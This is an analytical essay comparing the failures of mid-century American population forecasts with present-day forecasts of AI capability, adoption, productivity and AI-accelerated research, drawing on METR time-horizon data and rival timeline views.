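# Why confident mid-century social forecasts failed, and what that means for forecasts of AI's effects on society

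## Extending a trend: population forecasts that missed the baby boom and then its end

A social forecast is a statement about how people will live, believe, work or have children at a future date, definite enough for someone to check it later. Between about 1930 and 1975, experts confidently forecast slow population growth and then a population explosion, as well as mass famine, the end of religion, a life of leisure and mass unemployment. Most of these forecasts failed, and some present forecasts of AI's effects on society rely on similar assumptions.

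Many social forecasts begin with a trend that experts measure and extend into the future, and population forecasting is the best-documented case. Demographers publish their assumptions alongside their totals, and a census every ten years shows how accurate the forecasts were. In the United States, one small group made a forecast that failed, worked out why, corrected the method, and then failed again in the opposite direction. Their record therefore shows how far a better method can reduce such errors.

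### How demographers build a projection

In 1927 Pascal Whelpton, a demographer at the Scripps Foundation for Research in Population Problems in Ohio, prepared the first projections of the US population by the component method. Demographers now call it cohort-component projection (a cohort is everyone born in the same year, followed through life), and the United Nations and most national statistical offices still use it. The work goes like this:

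1. Start from a census, and split the population by sex and year of age.
2. Move every group forward one year. Multiply the number of 30-year-old women by the probability that a 30-year-old woman survives the year, and the result is next year's 31-year-old women.
3. Add the immigrants you expect at each age and subtract the emigrants.
4. Multiply the number of women at each age from about 15 to 49 by the birth rate at that age, and add up the products to get the year's births. Divide them into boys and girls (about 105 to 100), take off infant deaths, and enter the survivors at the bottom of the table.
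5. Go back to step 2 and repeat until you reach the target year.

In symbols, step 4 is

births in year *t* = Σ W(*a*, *t*) × f(*a*, *t*), summed over every age *a*,

where W is the number of women of that age and f is their birth rate. Adding up f alone gives the total fertility rate, the number of children a woman would have if she lived through that one year's birth rates at every age. In a country with low child mortality a rate of about 2.1 replaces the population. The output is a projection, the arithmetic result of stated rates, and it becomes a forecast once its author says the rates are likely.

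Nearly all the uncertainty in a population projection comes from the assumed rates rather than the arithmetic. Fertility is the least certain rate, because much of any future population is already alive and the rest depends on births that haven't happened yet. In *The Expected Growth of Population in the United States* (1960), Whelpton's colleague Arthur Campbell could call it "virtually certain" that the number of Americans aged 18 to 21 would rise from 9 million in 1955 to about 16 million in 1975, because everyone in the 1975 group had already been born and he only had to subtract a few deaths. Errors about births also compound, since girls missing from a projection in one decade bear no children in it 25 years later. The US total fertility rate fell from about 3.7 in 1957 to about 1.7 in 1976, and death rates almost never change that fast outside wars and epidemics.

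*Beyond Six Billion* (National Research Council, 2000) broke down the errors in old UN and World Bank population projections for individual countries. It found that wrong fertility assumptions explained three to four times as much of the error as wrong mortality assumptions. Migration mattered at least as much as fertility in that sample, which included countries like the United Arab Emirates and Liberia. For the mid-century United States, Campbell attributed most of the error to fertility.

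### The American forecasts of 1927 and 1945–46

Whelpton's 1927 population forecast was 0.5 percent too high for 1930 and 4.6 percent too high for 1940, because he had not foreseen how few children Americans would have in the Depression. It was within 0.5 percent for 1950, but only because the unexpected births after the war happened to offset the missing births of the 1930s. By 1955 it was 4.3 percent too low. Someone who checked the forecast only in 1950 would have thought it very accurate, and might have trusted its figures for the next 25 years.

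Publishing a range of forecasts did not solve the problem. In 1945 and 1946 Whelpton, Hope Eldridge and Jacob Siegel prepared seven series of projections for the Census Bureau, which ranged from 152 million to 177 million people in 1970. Campbell expected the population to pass the top of that range in June 1959, eleven years early. The 1970 census counted 203 million people, 26 million more than the highest projection. That error was larger than the 25 million gap between the lowest and highest projections.

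The error came from births. Even the high series had 18 percent too few for 1945–49 and 27 percent too few for 1950–54. In the medium series, the three demographers assumed that birth rates at each age would return to their long decline after a brief wartime upturn. This was a natural assumption, because the decline had lasted well over a century and the evidence against it came from a few unusual war years. But they built their range around that trend, so the range didn't allow for the trend itself being wrong.

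### How many children, and when

Campbell's diagnosis came from a technique that Whelpton developed after this failure. Whelpton followed each cohort of women through its childbearing years instead of comparing one calendar year with the next. This showed that many women who came of age in the 1930s had put off marriage or children, then had most of those children during and after the war. Meanwhile, younger women were marrying earlier than before and having their babies sooner. So the births of the late 1940s and 1950s included some that would ordinarily have happened in the 1930s and others that would ordinarily have happened in the 1960s.

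An annual birth rate thus mixes how many children women have with when they have them. John Bongaarts and Griffith Feeney put the effect into a formula in 1998, in *On the Quantum and Tempo of Fertility*:

observed total fertility rate = completed family size × (1 − *r*),

where *r* is the change in the mean age at birth, in years of age per calendar year. The reasoning is easy to follow if every woman has her two children at a single age. Say that age is 26 this year and rises by 0.1 each year. This year's mothers belong to the cohort born 26 years ago. Ten years from now mothers will be 27, so they will belong to a cohort only nine birth years younger than this year's. Ten calendar years have received the children of nine cohorts, each year gets nine-tenths of a cohort's births, and the rate reads 2.0 × 0.9 = 1.8. If the age instead falls by 0.2 a year, mothers ten years from now will be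 24, twelve cohorts will have squeezed their children into ten years, and the rate reads 2.0 × 1.2 = 2.4.

In this example, the annual rate rises by a third, from 1.8 to 2.4, although no woman has changed her mind about the size of her family. The formula is an approximation that requires women of all ages to shift by the same amount in a given year, and demographers apply it separately to first births, second births and so on. Mean age at birth cannot rise or fall for ever, so a rate of 1.8 that comes from postponement will return to 2.0 when the postponement stops, and a forecast that extends it will eventually be too low. The forecasters of 1945 worked from annual rates, and in those of the 1930s a delay in having children looked the same as a decision to have fewer.

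The timing of births explains only part of the baby boom. By Campbell's figures, women who married and lived through their childbearing years averaged 4.4 births if they were born in the early 1870s and 2.4 if they were born in 1906–10, and he expected about three for the latest cohorts. Family size had therefore risen by perhaps a quarter from its low. He reasonably judged this rise less important than timing for yearly changes in births, but family size matters more for long-run population growth.

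### The three-child family

After finding the flaw, Campbell and his colleagues rebuilt the forecast on cohorts. They now needed to estimate how many women would marry, how many births they would eventually have, and when the marriages and births would happen. The most important unknown was the eventual number of births, and they took the new step of asking women about it. In early 1955 the Scripps Foundation and the University of Michigan's Survey Research Center interviewed a national sample of white wives aged 18 to 39 about the children they had, wanted and expected. Most expected two to four, and those who had recently started their families averaged about three. Campbell used these answers to produce three forecast series.

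| Campbell's assumptions and results | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women who marry | 90% | 94% | 98% |
| Births per married woman | 2.5 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Age at marriage and birth | later than in the 1950s | as in the 1950s | early, as the trend ran |
| Births per 1,000 people a year | 15–17 | 20–22 | 24–25 |
| Population in 1980 | 215 million | 239 million | 262 million |
| Population in 2000 | – | 312 million | – |
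| Population in 2050 | – | 575 million | nearly 1 billion |

He relied on the low and high series only up to 1980, because he thought such extremes were unlikely to last, and he gave the figure of a billion only as an illustration. He extended the medium series to 2000 and, as a rough computation, to 2050, when it reached 575 million. That series assumed three births per wife. With 94 percent of women marrying, this is about 2.8 children per woman, a third more than the 2.1 needed to replace a generation. If mothers are in their mid-twenties, two generations pass in fifty years, so the population grows by a factor of about 1.34 × 1.34, or 1.8. That takes 312 million to about 560 million before counting immigrants. An extra 0.3 births per wife and a slightly higher marriage rate raise the projection from 575 million to nearly a billion.

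The 2000 census counted 281.4 million. Campbell's 312 million was 11 percent too high, or about 7 percent if one removes his allowance for people whom the 1950 census had missed. That sounds tolerable, and by the standards of 45-year forecasts it is. The age groups tell more. Campbell gave figures for the adult groups, so the children follow by subtraction:

| Age group in 2000 | Campbell's medium series | 2000 census | Error |
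|---|---|---|---|
| Under 18 | 104 million | 72 million | +44% |
| 18 to 64 | 176 million | 174 million | +1% |
| 65 and over | 32 million | 35 million | −9% |
| All ages | 312 million | 281 million | +11% |

Even the near-perfect middle row owes a lot to luck. Births after the mid-1960s were far below the medium series, so there were fewer American-born adults than Campbell had projected. But he had allowed for net immigration of only 240,000 a year, and by the 1990s it was several times that. The two errors cancelled, as they had in Whelpton's 1950 figure.

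Nothing similar seems likely to make the forecast for 2050 accurate. The United States had about 340 million people in 2024, and the Aspen Economic Strategy Group's *Demographic Headwinds* (2026) reports that the Congressional Budget Office expects the population to stop growing in 2056.

The second failure probably came from the way Campbell extended the survey's results to later cohorts, not from the survey itself. The youngest wives in the 1955 sample were in their early forties in 1976, when Census Bureau surveys found that American women aged 40 to 44 had about 3.1 children on average. The women Campbell's colleagues interviewed had roughly as many children as they had said they would. Women aged 40 to 44 in 2006 had about 1.9, but they were born in the 1960s, so nobody could have interviewed them in 1955. Campbell had stopped extending annual birth rates and started extending completed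 family size from one cohort to the next. His only support for that step was that three children seemed a moderate number. It fitted, he wrote, "the experience of ourselves and our friends."

Surveys of intentions are an imperfect guide even to what the people who answer them will do. American women who recently finished having children had, on average, a quarter of a child fewer than they intended, according to *Demographic Drivers of the Post Recessionary Fertility Decline* (2024). In the calculation above, reducing births by a quarter of a child per woman lowers the 2050 population by tens of millions.

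Campbell also expected the birth rate to dip from about 24 per 1,000 people to about 20 in the 1960s, purely as a matter of timing, because so many births had moved forward into the 1950s. If his audience saw reports of a falling rate, he said, "don't write off our long-range forecasts as improbable." The rate did average about 20 over the 1960s, but it fell from nearly 24 in 1960 to under 18 at the end of the decade. By the mid-1970s it was under 15, below the range in his low series. The shift in timing correctly explained why earlier forecasts had missed the baby boom, but it also gave demographers a reason to discount the early years of a real fall.

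He opened by saying that nobody can predict population growth with great accuracy, and that experts had often shown this and would show it again, but he did not change his numbers to reflect it.

### Why the UN came close

In 1958, at about the time Campbell was working on his forecast, UN demographers projected a world population of 6.28 billion for 2000. The National Research Council compared this with the UN's later estimate of 6.06 billion and found the projection 3.6 percent too high. The error is smaller if measured against the newer estimate of 6.2 billion in F&D (2025), the International Monetary Fund's magazine. Other UN projections for 2000 were between 1 and 7 percent too high.

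The Council gave several reasons for this accuracy. UN demographers add up separate projections for every country, so overestimates for some countries partly offset underestimates for others. Migration errors cancel out entirely in the world total, because people who leave one country arrive in another. Populations also turn over slowly. The World Bank estimated in 1998 that about half the people then alive would still be alive in 2050. Finally, projections are more accurate for large countries. In 20-year projections, the average error was 19 percent for countries with under a million people and 4 percent for those with over 100 million, which held about 60 percent of the world's population.

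Errors in different age groups also cancel out in the total. For Europe and Northern America, the UN's 15-year projections had 12 percent too many children under five and 12 percent too few people over eighty, but were usually within 2 percent for the ages in between. Campbell's figures for 2000 show the same pattern.

Forecasts for single countries were much worse. Their average error, ignoring its direction, was 4.8 percent at five years and grew by about 2.5 percentage points with every further five years, reaching 17 percent at thirty. It was about 3 percent even for the starting year, because forecasters often had the current population wrong. After Nigeria's 1991 census, for example, demographers cut their estimates of its population by almost 30 percent. This starting error dominates in short projections, but over thirty years it explains only about a tenth of the bias, and mistaken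 trends matter more.

The 3.6 percent error is correct, but it makes the forecast look somewhat better than it was, because a large part of the population of 2000 was already alive in 1958 or would be born to people who were. A stricter test compares the error with the growth the forecasters had to predict. The world added about 3.5 billion people between 1950 and 2000, so a miss of 220 million is about 6 percent of the growth. Campbell overshot US growth since 1955 by roughly a quarter.

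The UN's worst population forecast for 2000 dates from 1968, even though it had ten more years of data to draw on than the 1958 projection. Part of the reason may be that world population growth was near its all-time peak in the late 1960s, when several widely read authors also predicted mass famine. The Council stressed that fertility in several countries later fell faster than earlier trends had suggested.

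### The dispute over world fertility in 2026

Demographers now argue about a decline in fertility. In the UN's central projection, as F&D summarizes it, the world's total fertility rate falls from 2.24 to below 2.1 around 2050, and the population peaks at 10.3 billion in 2084. The UN also projects that fertility will rise slightly over the century in many countries where it is very low, though mostly not as far as 2.1. This projected rise draws on older ideas. Eberstadt and Norrick (2026) recall in *Will Nothing Stop the Incredible Global Birth Crash?* that demographers assumed for decades that the postwar decline would end with region after region settling at a little over two births per woman. A later version held that fertility would recover as countries developed further. Wolfgang Lutz and Guillaume Marois recently re-examined that belief with newer data at IIASA, a research institute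 in Austria.

*Terra Incognita* (August 2026), by the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick, argues that global fertility is probably already below replacement level. Its statistical model covers 236 countries and territories since 1950 and splits each one's fertility into a component that all of them share, to differing degrees, and a trend of its own. The shared component peaked in 1978, and the country trends now drive the decline. Of these trends, 219 point down, and none is levelling off.

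The two economists' case rests partly on birth counts. The news report *Humanity likely dips below replacement fertility for the first time* gives the UN's fertility rate for 2026 as 2.23 and the economists' estimate as 2.19 at most. They put world replacement at about 2.2 because more children die in poor countries. Births in Egypt, Mexico and the Philippines have been lower than the UN projected. Aris (2026), in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*, writes that recent births in 37 countries fell 1.65 million, or 9.3 percent, short of the UN's projection. If that is one year's shortfall, it is a little over 1 percent of the world's roughly 130 million annual births, enough to lower the UN's rate from 2.23 to about 2.20. This is consistent with the economists' conclusion, but their estimate is only hundredths of a child below replacement, and they say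 the data are not precise enough to identify the exact year fertility crossed that level.

The size and date of the peak matter more, and the forecasts differ widely on both. The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, a research centre in Seattle, published a rival forecast in 2020, which the American advocacy group Population Connection summarizes.

| Forecast | Peak population | Year of peak |
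|---|---|---|
| UN, medium (2024) | 10.29 billion | 2084 |
| Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (2020) | 9.7 billion | 2064 |
| Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick, if the trend continues | about 9 billion | about 2056 |
| UN, low (2024) | 8.95 billion | 2053 |

The UN's low series assumes about half a child fewer per woman than its medium series. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick in effect treat the low series as the likely one. (The UN also attaches probabilities to its projections, which a later section discusses.) The UN's record gives their view some support, since all the UN projections for 2000 that the National Research Council examined were too high. But a gap of about 9 percent in the mid-2050s would be a larger error than any of those.

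These forecasts also extend a trend to reach 9 billion, and they explicitly assume that the present decline will continue. The more important question is whether they repeat either of the two American mistakes.

The two economists seem to have avoided the 1945 mistake. They know that postponement lowers annual rates, and they expect a small rebound when it ends. The formula shows why the rebound would be small. Thailand's rate in 2025 was 0.87. If Thai women's mean age at birth is rising by 0.1 year a year, that rate corresponds to a completed family of 0.87 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.97 children. At 0.2 a year it is about 1.1. For completed family size to be 2.1, the mean age would have to rise by seven months every year, which no country could keep up for long. Kearney and Levine (2025), in *Why Is Fertility So Low in High Income Countries?*, follow cohorts of women instead of calendar years and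 still find smaller families and more childlessness.

Campbell's mistake is harder to rule out, because most of the women whose choices will decide the fertility of the 2050s are small children now or not yet born. The two economists offer two reasons why these women might have few children. One is that modern society, with its large organizations and formal credentials, makes it harder to have a third child and easier to have none. They call this a conjecture, and they arrive at the related idea of shifting preferences "more by elimination than by conviction." The other, which seems their best argument, is that nothing in an economy pushes fertility back to 2.1. Prices fall when goods pile up, but no comparable mechanism rewards couples for having children when the population is shrinking. Geruso and Spears, in *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility* (2026), reach a compatible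 but more guarded conclusion, that sustained depopulation is "a likely possibility."

Still, even if no force pushes fertility up to 2.1, it doesn't follow that one holds it at 1.3. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick point out that children come in whole numbers, so it takes very little to move a cohort's average from 1.8 to 1.3. If that is right, a later cohort could move back just as easily, and the sensitivity that makes the decline so fast also makes fertility in 2056 hard to forecast. South Korea's rate has risen for two years running, to around 0.8, but that is too short a period to tell whether a delay in births is ending or something else is starting.

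The UN's demographers also extend a trend, since they expect other countries to follow those where fertility has recovered. Neither they nor forecasters who expect fertility to stay low have evidence about women who are not yet adults, so users of these projections do best to treat the recovery as uncertain. *Long-term population projections* (Spears, Vyas and colleagues, 2023) does this by running one set of scenarios in which fertility stays below replacement and another in which it climbs back.

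A projection should therefore be stated with its assumptions. Campbell remarked that another century of three-child families would produce astronomical totals. Fernández-Villaverde did the same calculation for a shrinking population in *The Global Fertility Crisis Is Worse Than You Probably Think*, an interview with Derek Thompson. He asked what would happen if Thailand kept a fertility rate of 0.8 for 200 years without immigration. Each generation would be about 38 percent the size of the last, and the population would fall from some 70 million to about a hundred thousand. The arithmetic is correct, but the result is no more reliable as a forecast than Campbell's billion Americans.

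The technical paper says "Will they recover? We do not know," allows that AI or a changing mix of groups within the population could alter everything, and ends by warning against pretending to know. Elsewhere, dates for the world's fall below replacement fertility have been stated more firmly, but they have shifted. In May 2024, Omnia's *Suddenly There Aren't Enough Babies. The Whole World Is Alarmed* (2024) reported Fernández-Villaverde's estimate that it had happened in 2023. The August 2026 paper gives the date as "likely" 2026. In November, Fernández-Villaverde's *Foreign Affairs* essay *The Luxury of Children* (2026) put it in 2025 and said that humans "will see the world population peak around 2055 and then begin to fall."

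## Extending AI trends: capability, use and social effect

Demographers extended one series, the birth rate, and got it wrong twice. A forecast of AI's effects on society has to extend three series: capability (what AI systems can do), adoption (how widely people use them) and social effect (how society changes as a result). In late 2026 the three are moving at very different speeds. Capability has grown faster than most forecasters expected, adoption is rising gradually, and American productivity growth shows no acceleration.

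### How METR measures capability

The best-known trend line for AI capability comes from METR, a nonprofit research group that tests AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's time horizon as the length of task, in hours of a human expert's work, at which the model should succeed with a given reliability, usually 50 percent. METR's researchers estimate it in four steps:

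1. They collect tasks with checkable answers, mostly in software, and time skilled people doing them.
2. They have an AI model attempt the tasks and record how often it succeeds.
3. They fit a curve on which the chance of success falls as the human time rises.
4. They read off the human time at which the curve crosses 50 percent.

The curve has the form

log-odds of success = β × log₂(*h* ÷ *t*),

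where *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h* the log-odds are zero, which is an even chance.

The forum user tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, quoted two of METR's time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5: 2 hours 17 minutes at 50 percent reliability and 25 minutes at 80 percent. These imply a β of about 0.56, so each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by a little over 40 percent, and GPT-5 would finish about one in four of the tasks that take a person eight hours. A two-hour horizon at 50 percent reliability means that a model finishes about half of the tasks that take a person two hours, not that it can do any two-hour job or that it works for two hours.

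METR's first paper on the measure, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), put the doubling time since 2019 at about seven months. The last column below extends that trend from the March 2025 figure.

| Figure public by | Model | 50% time horizon | Seven-month trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | about 50 minutes | 50 minutes |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 1 h 20 min |
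| January 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5 | about 5 hours | 2 h 15 min |
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 2 h 45 min |
| November 2026 | best public models | up to 27 hours | 6 hours |

The figures for the two Opus models come from Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, and the last figure comes from Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. A forecast made in March 2025 by extending the long-run trend was too low by a factor of more than four within twenty months. The doubling time had been shrinking. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) estimated it at about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. Kinniment and colleagues now put it at about 3.6 months, or 110 days.

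The individual horizons are much less certain than the trend. METR kept running out of tasks long enough that the newest models failed them, and Cotra gives a 95 percent interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. METR (2026) had by then enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and doubled the number that take a person eight hours or more, to 31. The November figure rests on newer and harder tasks, so it isn't strictly comparable with the earlier ones. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis without treating the human times as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way.

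William Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI models. Extending a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. The best models had already passed the 2-to-30-minute range by March 2025, so the ease of that range cannot explain how fast time horizons have grown since then.

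A more serious limit is the kind of task measured. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) acknowledges that the original tasks were all software engineering or research, and that AI ability varies greatly between types of work. In November METR also tested models on tasks that call for judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff asked models to design new AI evaluations and judged none of the results useful, and models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One likely reason is that developers train models by trial and reward, which works best where a computer can check the answer.

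Ramez Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimated METR time horizons with data that OpenAI and Google published about work inside their own companies. At 80 percent reliability, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam estimated the METR horizons from the models' general benchmark scores, so the exact ratios deserve little weight. But even a large correction would leave a gap, which Naam says is widening.

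### Forecasters who expected too little

In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts, including his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events) and the general public had underestimated AI the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were a little too optimistic.

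Todd's clearest example is FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. In 2025 he forecast that AI would score 32 percent by the end of 2026 and 97 percent in 2030, and most of the other panelists expected less. The best score was 40 percent by the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026. Researchers were further off about new mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than a thousand researchers who had published at leading conferences, the median forecast was that AI would first solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to a Millennium Prize problem, the Navier–Stokes problem.

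Revenue also grew faster than expected. Superforecasters thought OpenAI and Anthropic would together reach $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, and by Todd's count they had reached $100 billion in July. Other estimates were too high, or may prove to be. Todd's own median for frontier revenue at the end of 2026 was $225 billion, which he concedes may be too high. Greenblatt had seen a reasonable case for an eight-hour time horizon by August 2025, when GPT-5 managed a little over two hours. In January 2026, Cotra forecast a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. In March she called her software forecasts much too conservative, but METR's November figure is only slightly above her median.

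Todd traces many of his misses to one judgment. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster pace would last or fall back to the older one, so he often forecast a point halfway between. The faster pace lasted, and many of his forecasts were too low. Because these misses are closer to one mistake than to a dozen independent ones, they are weaker evidence about the next two years than their number suggests.

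The American demographers of 1945 also leaned towards the older trend, and their forecasts were too low, while Campbell relied on the recent level and forecast too high. Neither approach is reliable in general, and the choice between them has to depend on what is driving the series.

Todd lists four drivers of AI progress: larger initial training runs, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), more computation while a model answers, and better software for running models as agents. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis from early 2026, estimated growth at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024, and predicted that it would slow in 2026 or 2027. Developers could expand reinforcement learning very quickly while it used a small part of their computing budget, but once it takes up a sizable part, it can grow only as fast as the budget. On this view the fast pace is temporary,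 like the rise in births in the 1950s that came from people having children earlier. But a doubling every 3.6 months is still tenfold growth a year, so the slowdown had not appeared by November.

### How many people use AI

Adoption is harder to summarize in one number, because surveys count different things. A quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures that *Fortune* (2026) reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. Among computing and publishing firms the share is above 60 percent, but those firms are a small part of all businesses, so the rest must average slightly under a quarter. People who build, write about or forecast AI mostly work in the sectors where adoption is highest, so they may well overestimate it elsewhere.

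Gallup (2026), in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*, found that 53 percent of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year in the third quarter, and 16 percent used it daily. This is consistent with the Census figure, because a survey that counts firms gives a two-person plumbing company as much weight as a bank, while most employees work for larger firms. Staff may also use AI without their employer counting it. Todd estimates that people did 5.7 percent of work tasks with AI's help at the end of 2025. Most forecasters had expected 4 percent, so they underestimated this too, though by much less than on mathematics.

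None of these shares can grow exponentially for long. If a quarter of businesses use AI, two more doublings would reach every business in the country. The amount each user does with AI can keep growing, and revenue tracks that better than headcounts do. But revenue is a flawed measure of adoption, because a few software companies running agents all day can account for a large part of it.

### What has changed as a result

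Output per hour in American nonfarm businesses was 2.1 percent higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November, which is at the low end of the range of the past two years. Unless something else was dragging productivity down at the same time, this rules out a large economy-wide gain from AI so far, but not a small one. If AI helps with 5.7 percent of work and saves a quarter of the time on it (an assumption for illustration), the total gain is 0.057 × 0.25, or 1.4 percent. Over three years that is less than half a percentage point a year, which ordinary variation would hide. Todd expects AI to assist 12 percent of tasks by 2027. If it still saved a quarter of the time, the total gain would be 3 percent, and the extra growth might begin to show.

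*The state of AI in 2026* (McKinsey, 2026) found that 37 percent of surveyed companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, the same share as before. The answers are managers' own estimates. They also count trivial and large effects alike, so the share could stay flat while the gains of that 37 percent grew. Profit may also be a poor measure of AI's benefits, because if every firm in an industry cuts its costs and competition pushes prices down, customers get the gain and profits hardly change.

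The forecasters Todd scored missed the faster changes but were mostly right about social effects, which have been slower. He and most of the others expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and there has been none (the evidence on jobs comes later).

### Why fast capability growth need not raise output

People have long treated exponential growth in one quantity as evidence of exponential growth in another. *Making AI Inevitable* (Mark Fisher and Severini, 2025) gives the example of the American historian Henry Adams, who started in 1904 with the doubling rate of coal extraction. He turned it into a general law of technological acceleration, extended the law to human thought, and predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 or earlier. Even accurate coal figures could not support a claim about thought.

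Bottlenecks are the simplest reason why such a step fails. If AI makes a share *s* of some process *k* times faster and leaves the rest alone, the whole process speeds up by

1 ÷ ((1 − *s*) + *s* ÷ *k*).

If AI makes one stage of a process *k* times faster, and that stage used to take a share *s* of the total time, the speedup of the whole process approaches 1 ÷ (1 − *s*) as *k* grows. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) uses the example of medicine, where AI may well speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. If discovery takes four years and trials take eight, an AI that made discovery ten times faster would shorten the total from 12 years to 8.4, and one that made it instantaneous would shorten it to 8. Further doublings of capability would save little more time unless the trials also changed.

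Reorganization takes time as well. Factory owners who replaced the steam engine with an electric motor but kept the same shafts and belts gained little. The large gains came in the 1920s, after owners had rebuilt plants so that each machine had its own motor. Narayanan and Kapoor had this kind of history in mind when they called AI a "normal" technology, like electricity or the internet, in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025).

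AI may also have to pass a threshold of reliability before it saves any time. Suppose a person takes *H* hours to do a job and *C* hours to check an AI's attempt, which is good with probability *p*. If the person redoes every failed attempt, the expected time with AI is *C* + (1 − *p*)*H*, which saves time only when *p* is greater than *C* ÷ *H*. For an eight-hour job that takes four hours to check, the break-even point is 50 percent. A model that improves from 10 to 40 percent has improved a lot but still saves no time. If it then reaches 90 percent, the expected time falls from eight hours to 4.8.

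This is also why a flat effect can change quickly. If many jobs have similar break-even points, one or two generations of models could push many of them past those points. The bottleneck formula allows an even sharper change. With *k* very large, automating half of a process doubles its speed, automating 90 percent makes it ten times as fast, and automating 99 percent makes it a hundred times as fast. Most of the gain comes from automating the last human steps. Several years of flat productivity are therefore weak evidence about the next year.

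In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues that conflict and political mobilization could make an extrapolated AI trend branch, reverse or shift abruptly. He thinks that just expecting very powerful AI could cause such a change before the AI exists.

### Two forecasts from the same evidence

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect capabilities to keep improving quickly. They disagree with forecasts of faster effects on society because they think the pace of those effects will depend more on how quickly people and organizations change than on progress in capabilities. They don't treat these bottlenecks as permanent, and they want institutions to reform, for instance by making drug testing faster.

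They also argue that a "growing chasm" separates AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers from its performance on open-ended ones. In their first tests, agents running on the best available models wrote AI research papers, which expert reviewers unambiguously rejected. This gap matters because forecasts of the fastest progress assume that AI will soon take over AI research, and much of that research is open-ended work such as choosing questions and noticing which results are important. METR's failed evaluation designs also support this argument, though METR's researchers don't share the general view behind it.

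The AI Futures Project, the group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, makes the opposing case. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) starts from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone sped up progress about 1.7 times (2^0.8 ≈ 1.7). They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather keep its AI researchers and no humans than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts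 at virtually all tasks before 2028.

Their argument is strong because AI research largely avoids the bottlenecks described above. The companies that build the tool are also its first users, and they can reorganize at once without waiting for a regulator or a customer. If AI then improves the research that improves AI, each advance helps produce the next. Suppose the next doubling of capability takes four months and each later one takes 80 percent as long as the one before. Ten doublings then take 18 months, and any number of doublings takes less than 20, which is the shape of Adams's line. If each doubling instead takes 10 percent longer than the last, ten of them take more than five years. A fairly small difference in this ratio separates an explosion from a slowdown, and a short series of noisy measurements can't determine the ratio precisely enough to tell which will happen.

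Tom Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the loop into three stages: better AI supplies more research labor, more labor adds to total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. Davidson thinks METR's findings greatly strengthen the case for the first stage. On the second, a doubling of speed without a shortage of computing power rules out the strictest bottleneck theories, but he thinks computing power could still become the limit later. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses METR's conclusion that there are no observed bottlenecks, but that conclusion leaves open whether one will appear soon.

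The forecast also relies heavily on thin evidence. The evidence concerns one company, and METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of what METR's researchers found most informative, and that much of that evidence could plausibly be read in several ways. If AI's share of the acceleration stays at 80 percent, METR's range of 1.3 to 3 implies an AI speed-up of 1.2 to 2.4 times. One of Lifland and colleagues' calculations assumes a speed-up of 1.2 times for May 2026, so at the low end it would have changed almost not at all since then.

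Less than three months before the update, even their most aggressive model gave a less than 4 percent chance of a 1.7-times speed-up by November. They say they reached no strong conclusion about why the model was wrong. Like Campbell, they rebuilt their forecast around the newest surprise. In their favor, the surprises in AI capability since 2024 have mostly been in the direction they expect.

### What would separate the two views

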